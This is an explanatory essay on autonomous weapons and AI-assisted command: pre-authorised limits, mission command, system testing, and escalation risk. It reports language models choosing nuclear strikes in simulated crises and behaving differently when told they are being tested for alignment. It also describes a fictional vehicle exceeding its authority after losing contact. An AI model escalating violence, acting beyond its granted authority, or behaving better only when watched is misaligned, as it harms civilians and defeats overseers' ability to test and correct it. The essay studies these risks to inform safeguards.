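At 15:10 the school closes early because of the fighting, and about forty children and parents start walking home along the coast road. A launcher pulls up near them. The aircraft's camera detects the people and the vessel holds fire, as the commander intended. At 15:14 the families hear an explosion and take shelter in a drainage tunnel under the road. The camera now shows only the launcher on the road, so every test passes again.

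Nobody wrote a limit for people who are present but out of sight. If the software looks only at the latest image, the vessel will fire. A safer design would do the following:

1. Hold fire as soon as people appear, and send the hold to the other nodes before any less urgent message.
2. Keep the hold in place when the people disappear from view. Only a person can lift it.
3. Show the officer where the people were last seen, which expectation has failed (that the school would be open until four), and how soon the launcher could fire.
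4. Carry on with whatever can't hurt them, such as moving the aircraft for a view of the tunnel entrance and warning the convoy.

The vessel could steer a missile already in the air to an empty spot chosen beforehand, if the missile accepts new instructions in flight. If it doesn't, nobody can correct the decision during those 20 seconds.

Holding fire could also lead to deaths, because the launcher could fire within six minutes and a hit on a crowded ship might kill more people than are in the tunnel. The officer may have to weigh those harms under the law of armed conflict. The officer can't rely on the limits to decide, because the commander set them without knowing about the tunnel.

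It would help to record the facts behind each permission as well as its limits. If the order states that a permission relies on the school being open until four, and the head teacher phones to report a change in hours that a camera could not have revealed, the staff can find and suspend every permission that depends on those hours.

### The Swedish drone test

A drone test in Sweden in January 2026 used limits of this kind. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar story, reports that a small drone, BAE Systems' ALMA, detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped a real explosive. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied and tested the drone's AI.

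People defined the drone's mission, set the parameters and pressed the start button. The drone also relied on a map drawn by a person, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, in TechRadar. So people set the area and the criteria for choosing a target, and the drone chose the vehicle. A pilot stayed connected to the drone throughout but did not intervene. If the pilot could have stopped the strike, a human was on the loop, although InternetUA describes the test as having no human involvement.

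The term "NATO-backed" is also easy to misread. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on aerial reconnaissance. NATO thus supported the company, but nothing suggests that it ran the test. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors' press release about its three-day winter demonstration at Karlskoga didn't mention the strike. The minister of defence attended the event, along with about twenty start-ups and technology companies.

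Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), published on 16 February, is the closest thing to a primary source. It may describe a different flight, because it names another drone, the Airolit S1, and its targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It also doesn't mention explosives. The company places the flight "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, so the account deserves some caution as marketing.

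The drone's software gives every detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for the mission, and passes the highest-scoring object to the steering software. If a better target appears on the way, the drone can switch to it without an operator's approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres and that no operator took part in the pursuit.

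Each of these features needs a limit. A ranking always has a top entry, even when every target on the list is a bad one, so the order also needs a minimum score. A drone that chases a truck to its last known position could follow it out of the approved area unless the boundary overrides the pursuit. Scaleout doesn't describe what happens at a boundary. The company also plans for ground stations to retrain the detection software on what their own units have seen, then combine the updates and send them to everyone. After an update, an order to strike "launchers" could cover different vehicles even though its wording is the same. Naming the approved software version in the order would prevent this.

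Both accounts come from or rely on people with something to sell. The test is fair evidence that a cheap drone can choose a target by preset criteria. But it took place on a closed range with no civilians, so it is hardly evidence that the criteria would work in a town.

The Russian drone attack that The New York Times reported in August shows how badly such a weapon can go wrong. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that AI chose the final target. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a peace campaigner's summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone had no antenna and that its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone carried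 a small Nvidia computer from the same family as the one in Scaleout's account.

If that is right, the drone had a narrow target type and a specific place to look for it. Those limits did not protect the people sheltering nearby when it missed, and without an antenna it could not refer the decision to a person. People also chose the target, and software that keeps to its limits will still carry out a bad order.

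### Commander's intent and the gaps in an order

Limits rule out some actions, but they give little help in choosing among the rest or in recognising that an order no longer makes sense. With human subordinates, armies deal with this through mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to them. When orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates act on the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army and notes that NATO has made it its main philosophy of command.

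A trained captain who had watched the families enter the tunnel wouldn't need a rule about tunnels, because the captain would know that the 150-metre rule was there to protect people, including people underground. Soldiers fill most of the gaps in an order before anybody notices them, because they have years of shared training and a common idea of what the army is for. A captain can also refuse an unlawful order, and can be tried for obeying one.

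Rule-based software applies a limit as worded. A current language model might well reach the captain's conclusion given a description of the scene, but a sensor would first have to report that the people had gone into the tunnel. Even after a hundred sensible answers, a commander can't be sure how the model will treat the next strange case.

Captains fail in other ways. They get tired, frightened or angry, and in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment people under pressure forgot parts of a briefing that the software retained. Software will apply the 15:45 limit the same way however long or bad the day has been. But thirty vehicles running the same software can all make the same mistake within a second, whereas captains who misread an order will probably do so in different ways.

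People may also credit a machine with understanding it doesn't have. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had bonded with the sergeant, when a quirk in its software had given too much weight to a familiar beacon. A commander who makes that mistake with an armed vehicle could leave an order incomplete and trust the vehicle to work out the rest.

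One argument for relying on intent anyway is that it will matter most when fighting moves faster than people can think. If the machines face a new situation every second, nobody can approve each response, and the purpose they were given beforehand is the main human contribution left. This is a good reason to state the purpose carefully, but it doesn't show that the machines will interpret it well, and faster fighting leaves people less time to notice when they don't.

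### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the purpose, the bounds and the acceptable risk, and the machine chooses how to act within them. Debates about autonomous weapons usually call for "meaningful human control" instead. Common definitions of control require trained operators, the means and time to intervene, reliable and predictable machines, and clear accountability. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant supervision gives up the machines' speed and depends on links that an enemy can jam.

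The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the term "advance control directives" in 2023 for something closer to a list of limits. These directives define well-bounded actions for a machine across a range of situations. They borrow from the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The newer paper bases the idea on mission command, which leaves the machine more to work out.

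Its main example is a fictional medical evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, but air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends the casualty by uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle presents three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, hidden one. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, to report at once if its exposure rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

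Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2–3%, and the vehicle informs the commander. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after hearing about it partway round.

The vehicle's choice looks right, because 7% of a 40-minute journey is less than three minutes and waiting by the tree could kill the casualty. But even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander and make a recommendation, and didn't mention waiting for a reply. The paper nevertheless treats the detour as exceeding the vehicle's authority. Two engineers could read that order and build vehicles that behave differently at the tree.

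The bigger problem is that the vehicle relaxes its limits for the sake of the mission when its link fails. That is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed vessel built the same way could lose contact, prioritise protecting the convoy, and fire at 15:50 as parents arrived at the school, even though its permission ended at 15:45. A commander would have to mark which limits the machine may stretch, such as journey time or fuel, and which should stay fixed even when contact is lost, such as the target type, the strike area and the end of a permission to fire.

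The paper also rates how well machines can follow the principles of mission command. In 2020, Robert Bunker rated them "yes and no" on shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and use the evacuation story to support the change. But they made up the story, so the vehicle's success in it doesn't show that a real one would succeed. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding. The ratings are better read as a list of what engineers would have to achieve.

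### Synthesized Command and Control

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, want to build the commander's authority into the software itself. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they argue that software increasingly filters and ranks information before a person sees it, so human authority moves earlier, to the people who design and authorise the system. Their fuller statement, *Synthesized Command & Control* in Breaking Defense, concludes that approving the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and prioritised targets.

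One proposal is for commanders to express their intent as constraints and weights that apply to every automated decision. In the harbour example, the planner might treat each missile as worth ten minutes of the ground vehicle's time. That preference would affect where it sends vehicles at two o'clock, long before any launcher appears. This is better than having a supervisor first see the plan at the end, when only the vessel is still in range.

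The mathematics is less convincing. The proposal treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), like the mix of low and high notes in a piece of music. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down to give the behaviour that results, S(f). In its simplest form this would be

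S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A commander who wanted a steady force might keep the slow part of the spectrum at full strength and cut quick reactions to 30%, so that the vehicles would stop chasing every new truck. But holding fire when the families suddenly appear on the coast road is also a quick reaction, so the same setting would weaken it. Turning quick reactions back up would restore both the holding of fire and the chasing. How fast something changes doesn't show whether the response to it is dangerous, so the force would still need a fixed rule for holding fire outside the spectrum.

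The Breaking Defense article defines S(f) inconsistently. In the text it is the resulting behaviour, but in the diagram's caption it is the supervisory constraints. According to the caption, influence also shifts from supervision to the machine as conditions become more dynamic. That is roughly the opposite of returning the decision to a person when something unexpected happens.

The two researchers are now adding fuzzy logic, which lets the person and the machine share authority by degrees instead of one holding all of it. Degrees make sense for how cautiously a vehicle drives. But a missile launch is all or nothing, so someone still has to choose the degree of permission at which a missile may launch, and that threshold matters more than the rest of the scheme. Neither the article nor *Losing the Loop* reports a simulation or an experiment, so for now the scheme is a way of thinking about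 command rather than a finished design.

*Losing the Loop* also warns that spreading authority across designers, commanders and operators makes it less clear who is responsible for an outcome. Its authors' own proposal, Synthesized Command and Control, spreads authority further by extending responsibility to the architecture that produces the decisions. If a weight of 0.3 contributed to a death, investigators would need to know who chose it, who approved it and whether the commander that day knew what it did. The proposal includes logs, but they would help only if they recorded the choice of weights as well as the shots.

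### Approving early means knowing less

All these schemes face the objection that a person who approves an action early knows less about it. Suppose a permission depends on ten facts, such as the school's closing time, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any hour. The chance that at least one has changed is below 1% after two minutes, 18% after an hour and 55% after four hours.

Early approval gives commanders more time to think but means they decide with older information. An officer with a 20-second veto window has a recent image but can't call the school, ask a lawyer or compare two routes. A commander who approves the mission in advance can do all three, but may not use that time. In the Minab school strike, staff had reportedly selected the target well in advance from outdated records, and commanders bypassed the warnings.

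A second reply is that the permission can expire after a short time or when conditions change. This is the best answer where the links work, because renewing a two-minute permission is almost the same as approving the action just before it happens. It helps less when a force is out of contact, because the machine can then stop only under conditions that someone anticipated.

Commanders have always approved some attacks in advance. Gunners fire at places they can't see and can't recall a shell, but a person chooses where it will land, usually minutes beforehand. The vessel's permission lasts longer, an hour and three quarters, and lets software choose the truck.

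The objection therefore applies less strongly to shooting down missiles over open sea than to striking trucks beside a school, where permission depends on dozens of facts that the commander probably couldn't list.

### Keeping a human tether

One compromise is to use limits for nearly everything but keep a person involved in the decision to use force. The April 2026 version of Synthesized Command and Control, in the second part of *Losing the Loop*, did this by requiring human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. The Breaking Defense article emphasizes these checkpoints much less, which makes the proposal weaker.

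Some products already divide the work this way. In an account published by the trade publication Defense and Munitions, the software company Auterion describes a demonstration in Florida in which one soldier directed a coordinated strike on three targets. The soldier set the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation, conflicts between the drones and the final approach.

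Ukraine's regulations prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy thinks that should change and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step.

Annett and Giordano would object that the last step is too late, and they are right if the person sees nothing else. A check at the last step works better together with limits set before the mission. If a commander has already settled the area, the target type and the weapon, the officer at the end only has to check whether anything has changed since the order. That is a narrower job than judging the whole strike again, and it may fit into 20 seconds. In the harbour, the officer could skim the last five minutes of video, which would show forty people walking into a tunnel.

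If uncrewed weapons must hold fire whenever they lose their communications link, an enemy can stop them from firing by jamming it. This gives the enemy a reason to jam the link and the force's own commanders a reason to ask for the rule to be dropped.

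## How the whole system is tested, and how it behaves against an opponent

Limits set before a mission protect people only if the software still applies them when links fail, vehicles break down and an enemy interferes. Testers therefore have to check the parts of a battle management system together as well as separately. They also have to allow for an enemy whose software may react to the system within seconds, and they can't get that software to test against.

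### Why tests of the parts aren't enough

Suppose tests show that the harbour vessel holds fire whenever anyone is within 150 metres of a launcher, and that the task allocation software offers every unfinished job to another vehicle. If families then appear on the coast road within that distance, the vessel holds fire, the software treats the strike as unfinished, and the ground vehicle takes the job, leaving its junction unguarded. Testing the vessel or the software alone would not have revealed this problem, because each worked as designed.

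Language models can also be less safe together than alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but 43% of the time by using them together.

An update can cause trouble even when it is an improvement. If a new classifier gives launchers a confidence of 95% where the old one gave 85%, a commander's 90% limit will let through shots it used to block. Adding a vehicle also changes how the others behave, because it adds bids and messages. Policies trained for a team of four may not suit a team of five.

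Nobody can test every situation. Ten vehicles that may each be working, damaged or lost give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states of the force. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, four sets of rules of engagement and three software versions raise the total to about 14 million. At a minute per simulated run, a thousand computers could test them all in about ten days. But ten vehicles also have 45 possible links between pairs, each of which can be working or broken. Testing every combination of those as well would take the same computers about 950 billion years, even without varying the order in which things go wrong.

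Engineers therefore test a sample of the possible combinations. If most faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as fog and a lost aircraft, the sample only has to include every pair of conditions. About 15 well-chosen runs cover every pair of states for the ten vehicles. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed that most faults need only two conditions in systems built from AI agents.

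### What tests of AI agents can establish

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Two months later, Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence such testing could justify in agentic systems, the kind of AI that Davidovic criticises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists.

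The paper's framework is the assurance case, which consists of a claim, some evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For the harbour vessel, the claim might be that it won't fire at ambulances, and the evidence might be 500 test runs in which it never did. The argument would be that those runs resemble the war it will fight in. Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part, because ordinary testing relies on assumptions that agents undermine. They sort eight such assumptions into four groups:

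| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent can undermine it | What testers might still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can describe the system's behaviour and inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources and combines tools in ways nobody listed | It keeps to a narrow job, and a separate program blocks forbidden actions |
| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | It remembers earlier missions, so it can change without an update | How much identical runs differ, and whether behaviour has moved outside that range |
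| Parts behave the same way once connected | One agent's plain-language output becomes another's input | How far a planted error spreads, and where it started |
| A person can understand the system and stop it | It acts faster and on more things at once | The paper doesn't assess this |

Some of the measures in the paper would suit the harbour force well. One is to judge every step an agent takes as well as its final answer. If a planner ignored a warning about a broken radar but picked the right launcher by luck, a test of the final answer alone would not detect the error.

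Testers can also repeat the same task many times from the same starting memory. If the planner's strike times vary by four minutes between identical runs, a new version that is one minute faster in a single test may be no better. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this kind of variation. When the officer corrects a label from "launcher" to "ambulance", testers can measure how long it takes for every agent that used the old label to change its plan.

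People can't read every step of thousands of runs, so developers often have a second language model grade them. The grader needs testing too. In research the paper cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

The paper is a review, and its authors didn't test any command system. They inferred the problems from how agents work, and many of the remedies they discuss are untested in military command. Classified programmes may have better methods. For anyone relying on a human on the loop, the paper's most important omission is the fourth group, supervision, which Richard and colleagues left out because measuring it requires experiments with people.

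### From simulation to use in war

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap and safe. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, for example, left out weather. The designers also have to simulate the enemy. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which AI played Russia in a conflict with NATO in the Arctic. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns, respect limits on escalation, and behave in ways experts found realistic.

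The next step is to connect real radios, vehicle computers and officers to the simulated battle. A program that takes a fifth of a second on a laboratory machine might take two seconds on the vessel's computer, which would use up a tenth of a 20-second veto window. Officers can also practise with scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a real missile launcher parked beside an ambulance.

Field exercises add dust, waves, engine faults and tow ropes. Testers should also cause some failures by cutting a link at a random moment, setting one clock wrong or feeding a false track to one node. Even a large exercise produces little evidence about rare mistakes. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, the rate could still be close to 1%, and a force that receives 1,000 recommendations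 a day would then get about ten wrong ones.

Limited use comes next, starting with jobs in which mistakes do little harm, such as carrying supplies. The software can also run in the background, making recommendations that nobody follows while the staff plan as usual. Comparing the two sets of plans shows where they differ, but someone still has to work out which was right. Most autonomous weapons must pass the Pentagon's senior review before fielding, even if the deployment is small.

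Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in service. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and feeding it a sample of the live data. A new review is triggered if the fielded system's behaviour moves too far from the copy's. The copy must stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline.

Investigators also need records good enough to reconstruct a decision. For a strike in the harbour, the log should contain:

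- the software version and limits in force on each node
- the data and messages each node had, with their arrival times
- the options the software rejected, as well as the one it recommended
- what was on the officer's screen, and for how long
- every approval, cancellation and acknowledgement

In a distributed system each node holds only part of this record, and that part is lost if the vehicle carrying it is destroyed. Nodes should copy the most important entries to their neighbours while the links work. Engineers need a complete record to replay the decision accurately. They can then change one input, for example by removing the camera's label, to see whether the software would still have recommended the strike.

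### Testing the supervisor

The supervisor is supposed to stop the system's mistakes, so a test without a supervisor is incomplete. Testers can insert wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the supervisor stops in time. Some should be obvious, such as a target outside the permitted area, and others subtle, such as a plan based on an old photograph. The supervisor shouldn't know which recommendations are planted, and a separate lock has to prevent the planted ones from firing a real weapon.

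Suppose the testers plant 60 wrong recommendations and get these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted | 60 |
| Officer noticed the error | 45 |
| Officer sent a cancellation | 39 |
| Cancellation arrived in time | 33 |

The officer stopped 55% of the 60 errors, and the rest got through for reasons that need different fixes. A better display might have helped with the 15 errors the officer didn't notice. The six that the officer noticed but didn't cancel suggest confusion or pressure to approve. Another six were cancelled too late, so they needed a longer veto window or a faster link. The testers also have to count the correct recommendations the officer stopped, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

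Testing how well an officer catches wrong recommendations takes a long time at a realistic error rate. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, the officer must review 6,000 of them to encounter 60 errors, which takes 25 hours at 15 seconds each. Even then, a measured catch rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Making 10% of recommendations wrong would shorten the test to two and a half hours, but people are better at spotting common errors than rare ones, so the officer would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in a war.

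Airport security partly solves this problem by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans during normal shifts. A military staff could similarly plant false low-risk recommendations over many months. Planting false strike recommendations during a real battle would be much harder to justify, because reviewing them would take time from genuine decisions.

Approval rates cannot replace this test. Richard and colleagues point out that these rates rise both when the software becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, and they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

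### When two systems react to each other

Tests on one side's range can't show how its system will interact with an enemy's. Suppose a neighbouring state has armed uncrewed boats outside the harbour during a crisis, and both sides have software that can return fire without approval. The argument that this could start a war goes like this:

1. Each side lets its software answer attacks at once, because waiting for a person could cost it the vehicles.
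2. One boat fires by mistake, perhaps at a false track.
3. The other side's software classifies the shot as an attack and returns fire.
4. The first side's software has no record of a mistake, so it treats the reply as unprovoked and answers it.
5. More vehicles join in before either officer has understood the first alert.
6. Both governments learn that they are in a battle, with losses on each side and no agreement about who started it. Backing down now looks like losing.

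How strongly each side responds determines whether the exchange grows. If both answer every shot with an average of 1.2 shots, the twentieth reply contains about 38 shots and, at three seconds per reply, comes after a minute. If both answer with an average of 0.8, the firing dies out.

A fault in the shared picture can cause shooting to escalate when it would otherwise die out. Suppose both sides choose to return 0.8 shots for each shot they receive, but one side's software counts each incoming shot twice. That side then returns 1.6 shots for each real one, and every exchange of fire multiplies the shooting by 1.28 (0.8 × 1.6), even though that side's response rule could have passed every test.

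Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) adds dangers that don't require an accident. A state that fears losing at machine speed has a reason to strike first. Once fighting outpaces political decisions, leaders have no time to exchange messages or look for a way out. Software built to exploit every opening might also attack when an enemy slows down to signal that it wants to talk.

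Laird is most concerned about nuclear escalation. Radars and command posts that direct Russia's conventional forces often serve its nuclear forces as well. If NATO sent a swarm against air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion, Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons.

#### The flash crash

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of "flash wars". Writers on the subject often have in mind the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report that year, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded more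 than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on fake orders from a trader in London, so the programs may not have been the only cause. Still, the crash shows that automated systems can react to one another and produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

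In some ways a war would be worse than the market crash. Nobody can pause both armed forces the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone, or undo a sinking the way exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A battle also tends to attract reinforcements, whereas falling prices attract bargain hunters, whose buying helps to stop the fall.

Physical limits make a war slower than automated trading, however. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second, but a boat with four missiles can fire only four times, and each missile may take minutes to arrive. The analogy fits cyberattacks, jamming and close-range drone fights better than it fits ships firing at each other from a hundred kilometres away, where an officer might have time to intervene between salvos.

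### RAND's wargame

RAND explored these questions in a wargame with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because an enemy may not be able to tell whether a boat has switched to automatic fire, and because the signal works by removing a person who could stop a mistake.

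The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them puts lives at risk. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can show that unintended escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is. The players were also imagining technology that mostly didn't exist.

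### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers can now run experiments in which AI plays the decision-maker. Most of these concern national leaders' choices, so they have little relevance to the simpler software that assigns tasks to vehicles. They are more relevant to language models that would advise a commander or draft courses of action.

The early results are now dated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, ran simulated countries. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. But in a Taiwan Strait game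 in December 2024, NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found that the people kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another, 329 turns in total. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

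GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for battle management, where nearly every decision has a deadline. But there were only 21 games, and only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one and notified only that player. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars began with such an accident, although the model had already chosen extreme actions.

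Larger studies show how unstable the answers are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 responses from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses in which the model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. When the researchers gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, so an officer who asked once could not tell whether reordering the options would change the answer.

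Small changes in wording can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy couldn't retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs whatever the scenario or language.

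In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the design of the games causes much of the escalation. Their AI players found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the objective from other differences, so they propose a few hundred runs with one model. If they are right, a commander's order could matter as much as the choice of model, since an order nearly always contains an objective.

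Models may also behave better in tests than in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Adding one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing.

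The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the answers. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. A military that tested the models only with obvious safety questions could badly misjudge how they would advise a commander, though this doesn't show that the models were being deceptive. Testers should compare results from obvious tests with those from tests that look like ordinary work.

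### The case for fast systems

Supporters of faster automation argue that a slower force may lose. This argument is strong for defence against incoming missiles and weaker for strikes on trucks or command posts, where a mistake can also widen the war. The same distinction applies to the default for an unanswered alert.

Machines could also be more restrained than people, because a separate program can forbid them to fire first. In the earlier arithmetic, the shooting dies out whenever the two response rates multiply to less than one, so a side with a rate of 0.6 can calm an exchange with an enemy whose rate is 1.5. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that language models escalated much less when the wording stressed norms. But an enemy can exploit predictable restraint. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained,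 its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost every time.

A third reply is that leaders still decide whether to go to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. Restraint was easier because nobody had died, so uncrewed forces may sometimes give leaders more room to back down. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. But a leader has fewer good options after a minute of automatic fighting than before the fighting starts.

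Experience may also reduce some of the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the relationship between AI and stability could change as armed forces learn more about these systems. They would have to gain that experience from exercises and small incidents, because the first large incident might be a war.

### Chinese military writing on AI command

*Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study of Chinese-language sources, reports that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought could no longer keep pace with combat. Many had taken a strong interest in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a sign of what AI might do for command. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

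The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare, the successor to "informatized" warfare, which is built around networks and data. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, Layton (2021) draws on a Pentagon report to describe Chinese work on automating command and control, predicting how operations will develop, and combining intelligence from many sensors. In the commentary on Russia, Laird writes that the PLA hopes AI will change warfare but fears falling a generation behind the American military.

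Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found that Chinese defence experts were also worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems, concerns American testers would recognise. The articles show what experts debate, which may differ from what the PLA has built or would allow its machines to do in a crisis. Each side can still feel pressure to hurry because of what the other writes about speed, even if neither has a working system.

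### Communication and restraint between states

States that distrust each other can still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and required the two navies to meet regularly. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. For the boats outside the harbour, such an agreement could set a minimum distance and a common signal for "this was an accident", and establish a telephone line between officers who know what their own software is allowed to do.

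In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is valuable, but it doesn't cover the conventional fighting that might lead to that decision.

Limits on the software itself would be much harder to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. Inspectors could watch a demonstration, but the owner could change the model or its instructions the next day. Agreements on visible behaviour, such as keeping armed boats ten kilometres apart, are easier to check.

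A state can also build in a pause without anyone else's agreement. The harbour commander could let the vessel shoot down incoming missiles at any time but require a person to approve any shot at the boats that launched them. Officers on both sides would then have time to talk before either fleet attacked the other. But the enemy's boats could keep firing in the meantime, so the pause can last only until the vessel runs out of defensive missiles.
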